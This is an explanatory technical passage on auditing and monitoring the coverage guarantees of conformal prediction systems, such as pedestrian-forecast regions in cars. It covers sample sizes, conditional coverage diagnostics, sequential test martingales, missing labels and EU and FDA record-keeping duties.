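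Checking a smaller δ takes far more cases. An auditor needs about 45/δ independent cases for an 80% chance of detecting a miss rate 1.4 times the limit δ (for example, 7% when the limit is 5%). That is 4,500 cases for δ = 0.01, 45,000 for 0.001 and 45 million for 10⁻⁶. Detecting a miss rate of twice the limit takes about 9/δ cases.

Frames from one journey give much less information than the same number of independent cases. If each journey supplies m frames and the correlation between misses within a journey is ρ, the effective number of cases is the total number of frames divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose 1,000 frames come from 20 journeys with 50 frames each, and ρ = 0.2. The divisor is 10.8, so the frames are equivalent to about 93 independent cases. A system with a true miss rate of 5% would then produce 63 or more misses in roughly a quarter of tests. If the claim is about single forecasts,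 an auditor can avoid this problem by drawing one random frame from each of 1,000 journeys. To check a claim about whole journeys, the auditor needs 1,000 complete journeys.

### Finding the cases where coverage fails

A system can pass the overall test and still do badly at night or in rain. Checking groups separately can reveal this, but each group has fewer cases. If the auditor divides the 1,000 cases into 20 groups of 50 and tests each at the 5% level, the test rejects any group with six or more misses. A group with a true miss rate of 10% has only a 38% chance of reaching six. Even if the true miss rate is exactly 5% in every group, there is a 54% chance of at least one false rejection. Correcting for the 20 tests raises the threshold to nine misses, but a group with a 10% miss rate then has only a 6% chance of being rejected.

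Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, let a classifier search for the weak spots instead:

1. Run the system on fresh cases and record for each one whether the region contained the outcome (1) or missed it (0).
2. Divide the cases into five parts. Train a classifier on four of them to predict from the inputs how likely the region is to contain the outcome, and apply it to the fifth. Repeat until every case has a prediction from a classifier that never saw it.
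3. For each case, subtract 1 − δ from the recorded 1 or 0. Reverse the sign if the classifier predicted coverage below 1 − δ.
4. Average the results.

If coverage is 1 − δ for every input, no classifier can find a pattern and the expected average is zero. Otherwise, a perfect classifier would give the average distance between actual and target coverage. In the earlier example, 95% of forecasts had 99% coverage and the 5% made in night rain had 19%. The average would be 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.76 = 0.076, or 7.6 percentage points, even though overall coverage is exactly 95%. Half of this comes from excess coverage in easy conditions and half from the dangerous shortfall in night rain. Braun and colleagues show how to separate the two.

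They compared their measure with older ones on simulated data with eight input features, only one of which affected the size of the errors. With 1,500 test cases, their measure was 9.1 percentage points for ordinary conformal regions and −0.5 for ideal regions with equal coverage everywhere. A common measure that groups similar inputs gave 1.6 and 1.4 points, so it barely distinguished them. Another, which searches for the slice of the data with the worst coverage, indicated a serious failure in both.

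The result depends on the classifier. Braun and colleagues recommend LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees. On average, a weak classifier underestimates how uneven coverage is, so a value near zero does not prove that coverage is even. The classifier can't find a weakness that depends on something missing from its inputs, such as a dirty lens that nobody recorded. The auditor should collect new cases from any suspicious group it finds and apply the binomial test to them, because the search tends to pick out groups that had many misses by chance.

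### A study that checked its own guarantee

The system's own decisions can create a group with poor coverage. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) studied a system that decides for each input whether a simple, readable model (a single decision tree) may replace a complex one (a random forest, which averages 1,500 trees). A small classifier, the gate, made this decision from the input alone and chose the single tree when that seemed safe. A violation occurred when the single tree's error exceeded the forest's by more than a set tolerance.

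The guarantee limits the share of violations among the inputs sent to the single tree. The method tries gate thresholds on calibration data and picks one for which the Clopper–Pearson limit on this share is at most δ. This is supposed to keep the true share at or below δ, except with probability β = 0.10. If no threshold qualifies, the forest handles every input.

Uddin and colleagues used 35 data sets of 2,000 cases each, with about 300 cases for calibration and 300 for testing. Testing six tolerances on each data set gave 210 settings for each value of δ. They compared the gate with a method that predicts the extra error and adds an ordinary conformal margin, and with a gate that uses a fixed threshold of 0.5. The table shows how often the measured share of violations exceeded δ, counting only settings in which the method sent some inputs to the single tree.

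| Target δ | Calibrated gate | Conformal margin on predicted error | Uncalibrated gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36% | not listed | not listed |
| 0.10 | 21% (7 of 34) | 62% | 88% |
| 0.20 | 12% (8 of 66) | 56% | 74% |
| 0.30 | 7% (6 of 82) | 56% | 62% |
| 0.50 | 7% (8 of 112) | 35% | 36% |

The 36% is therefore a share of settings, not a violation rate. At looser targets, the calibrated gate exceeded δ in about 10% of settings, as expected from β. Uddin and colleagues attribute the poor result at 0.05 to a shortage of safe calibration cases. Few settings had enough to meet such a strict target, so those that did were mostly borderline.

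Leaving out the settings with no routing raises the failure rate, because the guarantee counts them as successes. Over all 210 settings, the gate exceeded a δ of 0.10 in only 3%. At a δ of 0.05, it did so in at most about 6%, since a gate that meets the stricter target also meets the looser one, and only 34 settings had any routing. But a user who sees the single tree in operation cares about the settings that use it.

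Measurement error also inflates the 36%. A gate needs at least 45 routed calibration cases to meet a target of 0.05, and a borderline gate would route about as many test cases. If such a gate has a true violation share of 4%, it meets the target but has a 27% chance of three or more violations among 45 test cases, a measured share of at least 6.7%.

The code does not match the proof either. Uddin and colleagues use fixed-sequence testing, which tests candidates in a set order and stops at the first failure, to justify trying many thresholds. But their algorithm starts with the threshold that routes the most inputs and continues past failures until one threshold passes, so an unsafe gate has many chances to pass. If the true violation share is just above 5% at every threshold, the chance that at least one passes with 300 calibration cases is more than a quarter, not 10%. To fix this, the developer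 could start with a strict threshold that routes, say, the 60 safest-looking calibration cases, loosen it step by step, and keep the last threshold before the first failure. The published figures don't show how much each of these causes contributed.

The conformal margin on predicted error failed for a different reason. Its guarantee holds on average over all inputs, but the system routes those with low predicted error, and many of those predictions are too low. A more flexible prediction model raised the share of failures at δ = 0.20 from 56% to 72%. A car's planner selects forecasts in the same way, so an auditor should also measure the miss rate among forecasts that let the car pass close to someone.

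### Monitoring in service

A fresh test describes the system only at the time of the test. Repeating it doesn't solve this problem, because each repeat is another chance of a false alarm. If an auditor runs the 1,000-case test on new data every month, a system with a true miss rate of exactly 5% has a 38% chance of failing at least once in a year. In simulations for *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) recomputed an ordinary confidence bound with a 10% error rate as data arrived, and the false alarm rate soon exceeded 10%.

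Sequential tests allow the auditor to look after every case. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a running measure of evidence that starts at M₀ = 1 and follows the rule

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ × [1 + λₜ(zₜ − δ)],

where zₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The number λₜ is like the size of a bet that the miss rate exceeds δ. It must lie between 0 and 1/δ and may depend only on earlier outcomes. As long as the chance of a miss, given everything seen so far, is at most δ, M is not expected to grow. Statisticians call such a process a test martingale (strictly, a supermartingale). As with the products of e-values in the section on choosing the level, the chance that M ever reaches 1/f is therefore at most f, however long monitoring lasts.

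For a false-alarm probability of f = 0.01, the alarm threshold is 100. With δ = 0.05 and λ = 1.05, each miss doubles M and each correct region multiplies it by about 0.947. Seven misses in a row take M from 1 to 128 and set off the alarm. The table gives the approximate number of cases until the alarm for two bets when the miss rate is too high from the start.

| Bet λ | True miss rate 7% | 10% | 20% |
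|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 1,220 | 320 | 90 |
| 1.05 | no reliable alarm | 220 | 50 |

With a large bet, an auditor detects serious failures sooner but can miss small ones. Timans and colleagues therefore compute the bet from the average and variance of past losses and bet nothing while the observed miss rate is at or below δ.

Runs of misses can cause false alarms. After one miss, the forecast for the same pedestrian in the next frame is much more likely to miss too, so the chance of a miss given the past exceeds 5% even if the long-run rate does not. At ten forecasts a second, a single badly forecast pedestrian could set off the alarm in 0.7 seconds. The monitor should receive one result per journey, or one per pedestrian if different pedestrians are independent.

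A monitor may also need some tolerance, because almost half of the regions produced by a valid marginal calibration have a true miss rate slightly above δ, and a monitor that runs long enough will eventually detect this. Podkopaev and Ramdas track the miss rate in service with a confidence sequence, a set of confidence bounds that are all valid at once. Their alarm sounds only when the lower bound on this rate exceeds an upper bound on the original miss rate by a chosen tolerance. In an image classification test with a tolerance of five percentage points, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently triggered the alarm.

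### How quickly monitors react

A simple monitor reacts slowly after a long period of normal operation. With λ = 1.05 and a true miss rate of 5%, M shrinks by a factor of about 18 million over 1,000 cases. If the miss rate then rises to 10%, M first has to grow back, so the alarm takes about 1,030 cases instead of 220.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, avoid most of this delay by starting a new series of bets at every step, each with a reserved share of the initial evidence. The series that starts just after the change has no earlier losses to recover. In one simulation, an earlier method had a median delay of 24 cases for an immediate change and 216 for a change after 4,000 normal cases. The new method detected 90% of these late changes within 72 cases, compared with 245 for the earlier one. Liu and colleagues prove that the delay must still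 grow with the logarithm of the time before the change if the monitor limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

A monitor can also use the scores themselves, which carry more information than a record of hits and misses. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) ranks each new score among the calibration scores. The p-value is the share of scores at least as large as the new one. If nothing has changed, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor can test for a departure from this by multiplying its evidence of change by 1 + e(p − 0.5), with e equal to −1, 0 or 1. With e = −1, the evidence grows when errors become unusually large. The paper's weighted conformal martingales also reweight the calibration scores when the mix of inputs changes, so that a harmless change doesn't cause an alarm.

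The table gives the average delay, in cases, in detecting a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The comparison method is Podkopaev and Ramdas's approach, applied to misses. In the middle columns, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, and in the last two, false alarms average at most one per 20,000 cases.

| Data | Scores, 1% | Misses, 1% | Scores, one in 20,000 | Misses, one in 20,000 |
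|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Monitoring scores was three to five times faster under the stricter rule, but this advantage nearly disappeared on two of the three data sets under the looser rule. The alarms also mean different things, since a change in the scores does not imply a miss rate above δ. In one test by Prinster and colleagues, the unweighted martingale sounded an alarm even though a change in the inputs had increased coverage.

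An auditor should check which version of a proof the developer relied on. Early versions of *WATCH* left out an assumption that its main theorem needs, and the corrected version includes a counterexample with three observations. According to Prinster and colleagues, the missing assumption holds in the case they use in practice, so the experiments remain valid.

Even an ideal monitor reacts only after the harm has begun. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) points out that the system builds each region before observing the outcome, so a sudden, unforeseen change can make the next region almost certain to miss.

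### Late labels, missing labels and near-misses

A monitor needs the true outcomes to count misses. A car's sensors can usually record where a pedestrian was two seconds after the forecast, but a hospital may wait months to confirm a diagnosis. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method accepts labels that arrive later in batches. Its guarantee on false alarms still holds, but late labels make detection slower.

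Missing labels are harder to handle because they are rarely missing at random. Suppose a car loses sight of 10% of pedestrians before it can check their forecasts, and its prediction regions miss 4% of the others. The overall miss rate could be between 3.6% and 13.6%. Pedestrians who move unexpectedly are probably more likely to disappear from view, so assuming 4% for everyone would be optimistic. An auditor can get a fair estimate by checking a random sample of the lost cases by hand, for example with footage from a roadside camera.

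Other monitors need few labels or none. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) adapts Podkopaev and Ramdas's approach to unlabelled data. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) lists a method that combines synthetic labels with true ones. Liu and colleagues' monitor needs no labels because it tracks a number computed from the input, such as a classifier's uncertainty. It can detect a failing camera, but not a change in how pedestrians behave if they still look the same.

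When misses are very rare, an auditor could instead count near-misses, defined here as forecast errors of more than half the region's radius, including misses. If errors are exponential and δ is 0.001, about 3.2% of forecasts are near-misses. If all errors then become 20% larger, the miss rate roughly triples to 0.32%, and the near-miss rate rises to 5.6%. With the best bet for each and an alarm threshold of 100, a monitor needs about 3,100 cases to detect this change by counting misses, but about 570 by counting near-misses.

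This works only if the change affects both moderate and large errors. The rare camera fault described earlier would leave the near-miss rate almost unchanged, so a steady rate is weak evidence that the level for misses still holds. A rise in near-misses is still a good reason to investigate.

### After an alarm

The developer should decide in advance how the system will respond to an alarm. An alarm means the stated δ no longer has support, so the system should immediately switch to a more cautious mode, such as a lower speed or human control. The operator should also save the recent data before the software overwrites them.

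The next step is to find the cause, starting with sensor faults and software updates. To help identify it, Prinster and colleagues run a second monitor on the inputs alone. If both monitors sound an alarm, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to correct. If only the main monitor does, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, and reweighting old calibration data will help little.

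Switching to a larger region does not by itself provide a new guarantee. Timans and colleagues monitor many thresholds in parallel and report which ones the evidence has not yet ruled out, but they warn that the false-alarm guarantee applies to each threshold separately, not to one picked from those that remain. For a new guarantee, the developer needs calibration data from the changed conditions, a fresh test and a new monitor. Restarting the old monitor without finding the cause only lets a failing system run longer.

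Large fleets need a shared plan for false alarms. If 1,000 cars each run a separate monitor with f = 0.01, we can expect up to ten to raise a false alarm at some point. Pooling the results gives one alarm for the fleet and detects a fault that the cars share much sooner, but it may hide a fault in a single car.

### What the law requires developers to record

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to produce several of the records such an audit needs. They must document their data, test methods and accuracy measures, with test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. They must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and keep the technical documentation for ten years. The system must log events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also report serious incidents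 and plan how to monitor performance after sale.

These duties do not mention coverage, δ or calibration scores, so a provider could comply without recording enough to recompute C. Six months of logs may also be too short for a monitor that depends on late labels or rare misses. Cars, trains and aircraft come under separate EU safety laws, and the Act's requirements apply to them only through those laws. EPSF's request that trains record a model's inputs is more useful for an audit.

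The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postpones the obligations for high-risk systems and simplifies documentation for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. However, Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, lists monitoring and incident reporting as applicable since 2 August 2026 for one group of regulated products, so providers of those products should check the amended Act itself. According to a Council of the EU summary, the 2025 proposal for the amendment would also have dropped a planned common format for monitoring plans.

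The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a plan for future changes. The plan describes each change, how the maker will test it and what risks it brings. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. Such a plan could specify how to recalibrate a diagnostic model after an alarm and the δ that the new region must meet.

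These rules don't require the developer to keep enough records for an outsider to repeat the whole audit. The developer would have to keep every calibration score with its journey and date, the exact version of the model and code, each region issued in service with its outcome once known, and the monitor's betting rule and alarm threshold, both fixed before monitoring began.
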